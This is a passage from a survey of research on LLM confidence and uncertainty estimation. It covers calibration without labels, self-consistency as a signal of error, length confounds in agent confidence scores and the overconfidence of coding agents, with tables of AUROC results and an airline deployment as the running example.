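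| Model and benchmark | Before | Label-free method | Supervised scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.047 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Ministral-3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.111 |

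The label-free method helped in all six cases and beat supervised scaling in three. It did worst on LLaMA, leaving more than twice as much error as supervised scaling on both benchmarks, even though LLaMA's base model had a calibration error of only 0.021 on MMLU-Redux. Kong and colleagues think this base model gave too many low-confidence answers to be informative. A calibrated reference is therefore not enough, since one that always reports the overall success rate is calibrated but can correct only average confidence.

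The bigger difficulty is knowing whether the reference is calibrated. The paper suggests relying on prior knowledge of the model family or checking with a small labelled set. For Ministral on CommonsenseQA, the base model's own calibration error was 0.135, so the assumption of a calibrated reference was clearly false, although the method still helped. An airline that used this method without any labels would be trusting its reference on refund requests because of its performance on exam questions. The experiments measured accuracy, calibration and overall loss, so they don't show whether the corrected confidence ranks answers any better.

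### Estimates of average accuracy

The least ambitious goal is to estimate how often a model is right overall. In *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) built AEBench, a benchmark for comparing ways to do this. Their main experiments used Llama-3-8B on ten datasets. Averaging the model's confidence gave estimates off by 0.287 on average, so a model with a true accuracy of 0.65 might appear to have an accuracy of 0.94. Average Thresholded Confidence reduced the average error to 0.044.

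The best single-feature methods used regression to predict accuracy from uncertainty scores, with an error of 0.034. Fitting the regression required labelled sets of questions. A much simpler estimate from those labels, which assumes the model will do as well on the new questions as it did on the labelled ones, had an error of 0.035.

A change of task is the most important test of these methods, because accuracy on the old task is a poor guide to accuracy on the new one. The methods generally made larger errors when fitted on one dataset and applied to another. The worst case among the classification tasks was transfer from commonsense questions to spotting errors in summaries, where even the best method was off by 0.249. Errors were much smaller for transfer between similar tasks, such as film reviews and product reviews.

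A good estimate of average accuracy could supply the success rate that SUMMA needs to turn rank correlations into AUROCs. On its own, though, it doesn't show whether the confidence signal ranks successes above failures. Even if the airline knew that 900 of 1,000 tasks had succeeded, the 100 failures could be the tasks with the lowest confidence or the ones with the highest.

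## Do repeated answers from one model reveal its errors?

Low agreement among repeated answers limits the share of them that can be right, but we have to test whether high agreement means that an answer is correct. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested this by computing agreement without labels, then using the true answers to check how well it predicted correctness.

### Disagreement is a strong warning

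Some of the most favourable results come from Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, a paper from the student workshop of ACL, a large conference on language processing. They gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and drew five answers to each. The prompts were 50 mathematics problems from GSM8K, 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and 30 instructions with a constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. This gave 520 pairs of prompt and model:

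| | Majority answer correct | Majority answer wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers agree | 381 | 40 | 9.5% |
| At least one differs | 38 | 61 | 61.6% |

The error rate was therefore more than six times as high for pairs where any of the five answers disagreed as for pairs where all five agreed. An operator who reviewed only those 99 pairs with disagreement would check 19% of the cases and find 60% of the errors.

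Arana and colleagues also tried a repair. Whenever the five answers differed, they asked the model again and told it to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%. The remaining 7.7% corresponds to 40 of the 520 pairs, the same as the number of unanimous errors. The second attempt apparently fixed every error that disagreement had flagged, while the unanimous errors stayed. (Fixing 61 out of 61 errors with one extra prompt is surprisingly good, and other tasks may not allow it.)

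One of the three tasks makes agreement look better than it is. For the instructions with a constraint, the researchers compared pass or fail marks from a checking program, not the texts themselves. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.963 on this task, compared with 0.680 on mathematics and 0.656 on multiple choice. But an operator who has the checking program already knows which texts are correct and doesn't need agreement.

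This task accounted for 30 of the 101 errors. Given its AUROC of 0.963, at least 28 of those 30 must have involved some disagreement among the repeated answers, so at least 38 of the 40 unanimous errors came from the other two tasks. Those two tasks had 71 errors, so more than half of their errors were unanimous.

### How a useful signal can miss most errors

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested the models on three sets of multiple-choice financial questions from professional exams and on FinQA, which asks for numbers calculated from financial tables. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, rewording the question or translating it, and made three variants for each kind of change. Their consistency score compares the answers to the three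 variants and the original question. It is 1 when all four answers match and 0 when all four differ.

The results for 23,170 such sets of answers fit in four cells:

| Consistency | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Consistency is a useful signal. The odds of error are 801 to 1,577 when consistency is low and 1,213 to 19,579 when it is high, a ratio of 8.2. But 1,213 of the 2,014 errors, or 60%, are in the high-consistency row.

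Both can be true because the top row has about 8.7 times as many cases as the bottom row. The bottom row's error rate was only 5.8 times as high, so the top row still contains more of the errors.

If the airline's data looked like this, reviewing every low-consistency case would mean checking 10% of the cases and would catch 40% of the errors. The error rate among the unreviewed cases would be 5.8%, compared with 8.7% for all cases. That is a real improvement for a modest amount of work, but it would not justify treating the unreviewed cases as verified. The two-level signal has an AUROC of 0.66.

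The share of errors with high consistency also varied by dataset, from 48% on the easier of two levels of an exam for financial analysts to 58% on the harder level and 83% on FinQA.

Zhang and colleagues report that 77.7% of the high-consistency errors had the same wrong answer in every variant, and take this as evidence of stable mistakes. But the scoring method guarantees identical answers for every high-consistency error on multiple choice. If three of four answers match, the score is only 0.59, so a question can reach 0.8 only when all four match. Multiple-choice questions produced 942 of the 1,213 high-consistency errors, which is 77.7%. The reported figure therefore seems to be the share of these errors that came from multiple choice, with no FinQA error counted as identical. The researchers also found that the number of high-consistency errors hardly falls at stricter thresholds, but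 multiple-choice scores can't lie between 0.59 and 1, so raising the threshold above 0.8 removes none of the multiple-choice errors.

They also compared the two models on 4,264 shared items. The models shared 282 errors, 6.3 times the 45 expected if their errors were independent. Both models made a high-consistency error on 159 items, which is 3.5 times the same 45, but that ratio is not like-for-like because the 45 covers shared errors of every kind. Some of the excess arises because hard questions are hard for both models. The same question also appears in several versions, so a single shared misconception can count many times. Still, the result fits the shared errors that Gorbett and colleagues measured, and it is a reason not to treat a second model's agreement as independent confirmation.

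### A large audit on hard questions

Kaihua Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* uses harder questions and many more samples. Fifty-three people ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on questions from GPQA and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each of the 5,300 runs drew 50 samples for one question, for a total of 265,000 samples.

The twelve rank correlations between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) later calculated AUROCs from the same data of 0.61 to 0.68 on GPQA and 0.74 to 0.85 on AIME. Agreement therefore predicted correctness better than chance in every case, and quite well on AIME.

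This table gives the GPQA results for an operator who trusts every answer with agreement of at least 0.8. The last two columns are calculated from Ding's figures for the other columns and the overall error rates.

| Model | Runs with agreement ≥ 0.8 | Error rate in those runs | Error rate in the other runs | Share of all errors at agreement ≥ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 70% | 42% |
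| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 68% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% | 62% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% | 71% |

For GPT-4.1, the threshold barely lowered the error rate, from 52% overall to 48% among the answers that passed. Even when all 50 samples agreed, as they did in about half of its runs, the answer was right only 59% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate overall, but its samples agreed less often. Agreement of 0.8 therefore meant different things for the two models, and an operator who changes models can't assume that the old threshold still works.

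These figures have several weaknesses. The runs came from a graduate class assignment, the students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding later repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than mini (0.89 against 0.82) at the same accuracy of 0.48. But the rank correlations, 0.35 and 0.41, were too close to tell apart in such a small sample. Some GPQA questions may also have wrong reference answers. Since the GPT-4.1 models are now old and were not trained to reason at length, the 48% shouldn't be applied to current models.

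Ding also ran four smaller experiments:

- **Other signals.** On 50 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini's agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness. Stated confidence, averaged over ten requests, had 0.21. The probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its own answer was right had 0.19. The intervals were too wide to rank the three, and agreement's ran from 0.05 to 0.57. Stated confidence was readable for only 39 of the 50 GPQA questions and 3 of 50 from AIME.
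- **Option order.** Ding put the options of 48 GPQA questions in two new random orders. GPT-4.1 mini's majority vote kept the same content across the orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Some of the agreement on multiple choice is therefore agreement on a letter. Mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29%, but one random order should be about as hard as another, so much of that fall may be chance.
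- **Routing.** A simulated system sent questions with low agreement to a more expensive model. At best it answered 36% correctly, compared with 34% for random routing and 40% for always using mini. Escalation could hardly have worked well, because the most expensive model, GPT-4.1, was right only 33% of the time. This says little about escalation to a model that is actually better.
- **Claude models.** On 48 GPQA questions with ten samples each, Claude Opus 4.7 had agreement of at least 0.8 on 88% of questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the error rate at the same threshold was 20%, and its rank correlation was 0.74 compared with 0.44 for Opus. Ding couldn't control the sampling temperature (the setting for how random the samples are), and the intervals for the two correlations overlap.

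GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions they both got wrong. Their preferences for particular answer letters would lead to about five such matches.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines unanimous mistakes precisely. It compares a model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most probable next token, with 15 more answers drawn at random. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 others mean the same thing as it does, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

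They counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. This makes agreement less useful for finding the remaining errors. For example, if a model's inconsistent errors fall from 100 to 30 while its self-consistent errors stay at 30, the share of errors that agreement can't flag rises from 23% to 50%.

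Tan and colleagues then tested how well several signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the range of AUROCs over four models and two datasets:

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model asked whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
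| Predictor trained on internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails largely because of how self-consistent errors are defined. All the samples for such an error mean the same thing, so their entropy is about as low as it can be, and correct answers can't score much lower. The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't involve those signals. They also got worse, which suggests that a model's repeated mistakes resemble its correct answers in other ways. The trained predictor held up best, but it needs labels.

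Adding a predictor trained on another model's activations helped somewhat, raising the last range from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Tan and colleagues argue that self-consistent errors rarely overlap between models, since Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B did. But whether 9.6% is low depends on how often Llama makes self-consistent errors overall. If it made them on 3% of all questions, 9.6% would be more than three times the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent.

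### Why wrong answers agree

Some agreement among wrong answers is unavoidable. With 50 samples and four options, at least 13 samples must give the same answer, and the most common answer will usually have a few more by chance. Zhang, Tang and colleagues measured how much of the agreement in Ding's data arose this way.

They took only the runs in which the most common answer was wrong, and compared their agreement with two simulations. In the first, each question keeps its observed difficulty, but wrong samples spread evenly over the wrong options. In the second, wrong samples follow the preferences that the model showed in other runs of the same question. If most wrong answers in those runs were B, for example, most simulated wrong answers are also B. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, converting their index back into agreement gives approximately:

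| | Average agreement when the most common answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers spread evenly | 0.38 |
| Wrong answers follow the question's usual preferences | 0.79 |
| Observed | 0.87 |

Chance alone therefore explains less than half of the agreement, and most of the rest comes from a pull towards one particular wrong answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues call all the agreement that the second simulation reproduces "mechanical", but this includes the effect of the pull, so their split doesn't separate chance from bias. The pull could come from a misconception in the training data, a misleading question or a wrong reference answer, and the method can't tell which.

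The second simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The researchers also sampled five open-weight models with one fixed prompt, and for these the simulation reproduced all of the agreement on both benchmarks. This is expected because separate requests with the same prompt and settings are independent draws from one distribution. The remaining agreement in Ding's data probably comes from differences between the students' prompts, and the researchers found that run-to-run variation in preferences was more than enough to account for it. However, the two datasets also differ in model family and sampling settings.

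Changing the prompt can therefore provide information that drawing more samples from the same prompt can't. Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared pairs of runs in which different students asked GPT-4.1 mini the same GPQA question. In 17% of the 70 pairs where at least 98% of one run's samples agreed, the other run had a different most common answer. Resampling an identical prompt would almost never change the most common answer when agreement is that high. An operator could expose some of these unstable answers by varying the wording and shuffling any options between samples. This wouldn't expose all errors, since the financial study varied its questions this way and 60% of errors still had high consistency.

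### Reasoning makes errors rarer but more alike

Models that reason before answering differ from older ones in many ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reasoning. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) avoided this problem by testing Qwen3 models, which use the same weights to answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. Althoubi sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from models with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

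Its main measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. If $n$ of the answers are wrong and $n_a$ of those give the particular answer $a$, the probability is

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For example, if six answers are wrong, four of them saying 12 and two saying 15, it is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5) = 0.47. Averaged over problems with at least two wrong answers, the results were:

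| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions, ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

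Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning than without it in all ten comparisons. This may be because reasoning corrects the easier mistakes and leaves only problems with a tempting wrong answer. To test this, Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems where the model gave at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning. The probability that wrong answers matched still rose with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.12 instead of 0.13. Several of the individual differences could be noise, so the evidence is mainly their consistent direction.

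Reasoning also made the models wrong much less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average, and from 80% to 17% for the 8B model on AIME. An operator would usually want reasoning switched on, even though the remaining errors are somewhat harder to spot. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500 combined, agreement's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the 8B model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32B model.

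Even so, agreement was the best single signal in the study. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals, including agreement, token probability and answer length, on MATH-500 and tested it on the other benchmarks. The combination's AUROC, averaged over eight models, was no better than that of agreement alone.

### When agreement is informative

The answer format matters a great deal. These are the AUROCs of agreement for the same Qwen3 models on three benchmarks, with the 8B model first in each cell:

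| Benchmark | Possible answers | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | unlimited | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.92, 0.94 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 0.85, 0.87 | 0.72, 0.77 |
| GPQA | 4 | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.74, 0.77 |

MATH-500 is also the easiest of the three, so format may not be the only cause. But AIME was harder than GPQA for the GPT-4.1 models, and agreement still worked better on AIME. Two random wrong guesses match a third of the time when there are four options, but almost never when there are a thousand possible answers. A match between free-form answers is therefore stronger evidence that the model is not guessing at random, although its reasoning may still be wrong.

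Multiple choice also produces lucky guesses, which no signal from the model can distinguish from unlucky ones. Althoubi derives a ceiling on AUROC for a model that either knows the answer or guesses evenly. Let $a$ be its accuracy and $c$ the chance of guessing right. The share of questions it knows is then $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$, and the highest possible AUROC is

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{(1-K)\,c}{2a}.$$

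The first term is the share of correct answers that the model knew, which a perfect signal would rank above every error. The second covers lucky guesses, which rank above an error half the time. Google's Gemma-3-12B scored 0.386 on GPQA, so it knew about 18% of the answers and had a ceiling of 0.73. Its AUROC of 0.61 is still weak, but less weak than it looks when compared with 1. MMLU-Pro has ten options and accuracy is higher there, so the ceiling is about 0.98 or more and guessing explains little of the weak results. The formula also assumes that the model has no false beliefs. A model that favors wrong answers because of false beliefs makes fewer lucky guesses, so its true ceiling can be higher.

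Agreement among repeated answers is a useful signal only if the model is reasonably capable at the task. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small Qwen and Llama models on hard science questions. In the group with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Llama was more accurate in its lowest-agreement group, so a threshold on agreement would have kept the less accurate group. The comparison of Opus with Sonnet suggests that a more capable model doesn't always give a better signal.

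Finally, the scores have to be spread out, which an operator can check without labels. If the answers are unanimous on 95% of tasks, agreement can flag at most the other 5%, and any errors in the unanimous answers will go unnoticed. A wide spread isn't sufficient, though, because a model's answers can vary on many tasks without being wrong more often on those tasks.

Agreement is thus most promising for a capable model that gives short free-form answers and often disagrees with itself. The airline's agent is a harder case because it carries out actions over many steps, which none of these studies tested. Before relying on agreement, the airline would need true labels for a sample of the agent's high-agreement cases, because such cases can contain most of the errors, as they did for GPT-4.1 on GPQA.

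## Does a high score show foresight, or only that some tasks are longer or harder?

Unlike single answers, an agent's runs vary in their number of steps, which can confound the correlation between score and success. Failed runs are often longer than successful ones, because a run usually stops when the agent reaches its goal, while a stuck agent continues until it hits a step limit. Any score that falls as a run gets longer will then appear to predict failure, even if it is unrelated to how well the agent is doing.

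Failed runs can be much longer than successful ones. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran three models ten times on each of 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, with a limit of 50 steps. Failed runs took 46 to 48 steps on average, and successful runs took 15 to 23. Someone who knew only the number of steps could identify most of the failures, but only after the runs had ended.

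### Replacing the confidence with random numbers

Matsnev tested how much of a confidence signal's apparent success comes from length. GPT-5.1 stated a confidence between 0 and 1 at every step, under three different prompts. The tasks came from ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and REAL (copies of 11 real websites), with 100 tasks for each prompt and benchmark. Multiplying the step confidences gave one score per run. Matsnev then recalculated the scores with two substitutes that contain nothing from the agent's own confidence: a random number between 0 and 1 for each step, and 1 divided by the number of steps. The table shows the range of AUROCs over the three prompts:

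| Score | WebShop | ALFWorld | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of stated confidences | 0.78–0.88 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.46–0.66 |
| Product of random numbers | 0.71–0.81 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.40–0.54 |
| 1/length | 0.74–0.84 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.38–0.53 |

On ALFWorld, random numbers predicted success about as well as the agent's confidence did, and length alone predicted it better under every prompt. On WebShop, stated confidence beat length by only 0.02 to 0.05, a small margin for 100 tasks. On REAL, length predicted success poorly, and so did confidence under two of the three prompts.

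Multiplication encodes length because every factor below 1 makes the product smaller. Here are two made-up runs:

| | Steps | Confidence at each step | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 5 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Run B | 30 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.95 |

The agent was more confident at every step of run B, but the product ranks run B lower. The geometric mean, the $T$-th root of the product for a run of $T$ steps, ranks run B higher.

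Matsnev's printed formula includes the $T$-th root, but the results fit only a plain product. If successful runs take 20 steps and failed ones take 50, random numbers would have an AUROC of about 0.52 with the root, because their geometric mean stays near 0.37 regardless of length, whereas the reported values are 0.92 or more.

The Brier scores also suggest that the random numbers were multiplied without taking the root. The plain product of 20 random numbers is practically zero, and scoring every run zero gives a Brier score equal to the success rate. Under the first prompt, the agent succeeded on 57.5% of the ALFWorld tasks, and the random scores had a Brier score of 0.557. Taking the root would have given about 0.29. Matsnev seems to have multiplied the real confidences without the root too, since their product had an AUROC of 0.91 while their ordinary average had only 0.65. A geometric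 mean would usually rank runs much as the average does.

Using the same step confidences, Matsnev got an AUROC of 0.71 from the lowest and 0.85 from the last. An evaluator who tries all four ways of combining steps and reports the best could therefore credit the agent with a gain that comes from the choice of formula. The 0.85 may also reflect some hindsight, because the last step of a failed run often comes after dozens of fruitless ones.

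### Four comparisons

A step's confidence can be higher in a successful run for three reasons: the task is easy, this attempt is going well, or the step comes at a different point in the run. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* separates these with four versions of AUROC. In all four, every step takes the outcome of its whole run as its label, and only the choice of which steps to compare changes:

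- Pooled: any step of a successful run against any step of a failed run, whatever the task.
- Between tasks: the same pairs, but with each step's confidence replaced by the average for its task, so that only differences between tasks count.
- Within a task: steps of successful attempts against steps of failed attempts at the same task.
- Within a task at equal depth: the same, but only for steps with the same number, such as step 7 of one attempt against step 7 of another.

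The study also computes a depth-only baseline, which ignores confidence and gives earlier steps higher scores. This baseline can still reach a high AUROC. Suppose a successful run has 3 steps and a failed run has 10. Pairing each step of one run with each step of the other gives 30 pairs. The successful run's step comes earlier in 24 pairs and ties in 3. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 25.5/30 = 0.85.

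These are the results for two untrained Qwen2.5 agents on 128 ALFWorld tasks, with several attempts at each:

| Comparison | 7B agent | 14B agent | Depth only, 7B | Depth only, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all steps | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pooled, first step | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.83 | – | – |
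| Within a task, all steps | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Within a task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Within a task at equal depth, all steps | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Over all steps, depth alone predicts success better than stated confidence does for both agents, so a pooled AUROC of 0.74 is not evidence of foresight. The first three steps are more informative because depth can't help predict success there. Both agents' confidence ranked tasks well at that stage, but the 14B agent's did not separate good attempts from bad ones at the same task, and the 7B agent's did so only weakly. When steps at equal depth are compared over the whole run, the AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.62 are low but clearly above chance, so stated confidence does carry some information about how an attempt is going.

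The within-task figures for the first three steps are based on only 20 and 22 tasks, because a task counts only if the agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. On most of the 128 tasks, the agent always succeeded or always failed.

The right comparison depends on the decision. If the airline wants to choose which requests to give to its staff, it needs to identify those its agent will probably fail, even if the only reason is that they are hard. It should therefore compare confidence between tasks, using only the confidence available when it has to choose. If the airline runs the agent three times on one request and keeps one of the results, all three attempts face the same difficulty, so only the within-task comparison is relevant. The 7B agent's early confidence would be quite useful for choosing which requests to give to staff, but nearly useless for choosing among attempts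 at the same request.

Some decisions need a comparison that is not among the four. For example, an operator who watches many runs and wants to interrupt the most doubtful ones at step 20 should compare different tasks at the same step. The pooled first-step figures come from such a comparison, and at 0.56 and 0.60 they are much weaker than the pooled figures for all steps.

### What training changed

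The same study trained the 7B agent to state its confidence more accurately. At each step, the reward for stating confidence $c$ was $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The first experiments used recorded runs from ALFWorld, TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop. The table gives pooled AUROCs, with low token entropy (less spread in the token probabilities) counted as high confidence.

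| Signal | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence, after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Token entropy, before training | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy, after training | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Step number and output length only, after training | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Token entropy was a better signal than the model's confidence in all three environments before training, but a worse one afterward. Average entropy fell about sixfold as the model became more certain of its wording, and on TextWorld and WebShop low entropy became a sign of failure. On ALFWorld, entropy lost less of its predictive value and stayed almost as good a signal as the trained confidence.

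A simple predictor that used only depth (the step number) and the length of the agent's output beat the trained confidence on two of the three environments (last row), which makes the improvement look less impressive. After the study controlled for depth and output length, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained confidence was close to chance. So the agent did learn something beyond depth, though the WebShop figure rests on only about 20 steps from successful runs.

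The recorded data had one run per task, so it couldn't show whether the agent had learned to judge tasks or individual attempts, but training on live ALFWorld runs could. Across four versions of the reward, the pooled AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The between-task AUROC rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, although only one of those gains was statistically clear. The within-task AUROC did not improve on the few tasks where the comparison was possible. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The agent had apparently learned to recognise sooner which tasks it would fail.

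The study also reports an early within-task gain on live TextWorld runs. But the average over all eligible tasks rose only from 0.48 to 0.51, and a control agent rewarded for answer format but not for calibration reached 0.52. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the calibration reward taught the agent to judge its own attempts.

### Task averages and single runs

Published results for multi-step agents range from near-useless to excellent, partly because the studies rank different things. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, correlated average uncertainty with success rates over ten robot tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether coding agents could predict the outcome of a single run. The table sets these beside two other studies:

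| Study | What it ranks | AUROC | Spearman's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues | 10 tasks, by average | – | 0.44 to 0.71 |
| Ma and colleagues | 134 to 200 tasks, with ten runs each | 0.64 to 0.96 | 0.25 to 0.83 |
| Oh and colleagues | single runs | 0.47 to 0.69 | −0.06 to 0.33 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | 100 single runs | 0.51 to 0.64 | – |

The two studies that average over a task's runs have the highest figures. Averaging removes the luck of individual runs, much as binning does, and leaves only differences between tasks.

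The robot study's signal is the disagreement between two copies of a robot policy, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Römer and colleagues measured it on each task's starting images. With the sign reversed, its rank correlation with success, averaged over successive rounds of further training, was 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for three policies. Averaging over rounds adds no new tasks, so each coefficient still comes from only ten, and luck matters as much as it does with ten bins.

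Three of the ten tasks were in the policies' initial training data. Suppose these three had the highest success rates, and a signal ranked them above the seven new tasks but ordered the tasks within each group at random. Its expected rank correlation with success would be 0.64. The real gap between familiar and new tasks probably shrank as the policies saw more demonstrations, but much of the reported correlation could still come from recognising familiar tasks.

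Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of the same benchmark in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*. Their signal needs only one policy and measures how far a new situation lies from the training demonstrations. It ranked tasks as well as the disagreement signal did, but they concluded that the test mainly measures whether a signal can identify which tasks the training data cover. Within a task, random variation in the robot's movements hides most of the reproducible differences. They therefore added tests that alter the camera view, the instruction or the robot's state within a task. In these tests, one version of their signal was better than disagreement at choosing which situations to pass to a stronger policy.

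Römer and colleagues also tested the signal on single runs, raising an alarm when uncertainty crossed a threshold. The balanced accuracy was 72%, so the signal can do more than rank tasks. But an alarm has more chances to go off in a longer run, so a length baseline is important here too.

The signal in GraphACM depends on length in a less obvious way. For each situation that at least two of the ten runs reached, it measures how often those runs then chose the same action. It weights each situation by the number of runs that reached it, adds up the results, and divides by the total number of actions. A situation that only one run reached adds nothing to the sum, but the action taken there still counts in the total. Ten runs that take the same 15 actions through 15 different situations and stop would score 1. If each run then continued for another 35 steps through situations that no other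 run reached, the score would fall to 0.3.

This score had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.96 on ALFWorld, where failed tasks took two to three times as many steps as successful ones. Ma and colleagues compared it with seven other signals, but not with average length. They did show that without the division, the score ranked failed ALFWorld tasks above successful ones. On WebShop, the AUROC was only 0.64 to 0.72, possibly because even unsuccessful runs followed the same routine of searching, clicking and buying. The score applies to the whole task, so it can't show which of the ten runs failed.

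Oh and colleagues averaged each signal over a run's turns, which removes most of the direct effect of length. Their highest rank correlation was 0.33, for GPT-4.1's stated confidence on tau2-bench's telecom tasks. For Kimi-K2.5 on the same tasks, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.66 but a rank correlation of only 0.10. Kimi succeeded on 96.5% of the tasks, so even a perfect signal could reach a rank correlation of only 0.32.

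### Overconfidence in coding agents

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software changes. They asked each model to estimate the probability of success before, during and after each run. The same model did the coding and the judging, but in separate sessions, and the judge could not run any tests.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
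| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average confidence after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the run | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after the run, when told to look for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident, and seeing the finished code didn't help them tell good runs from bad ones. Their forecasts before the run did slightly better, though the intervals overlap widely. A plausible-looking solution may have reassured the model judging it. In one run that failed, one of the models gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact setting a browser required, then 82% after seeing a neat solution.

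Telling the judge to look for bugs lowered its confidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell by about the same amount on successes and failures, so calibration improved but ranking did not. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failures, but with 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

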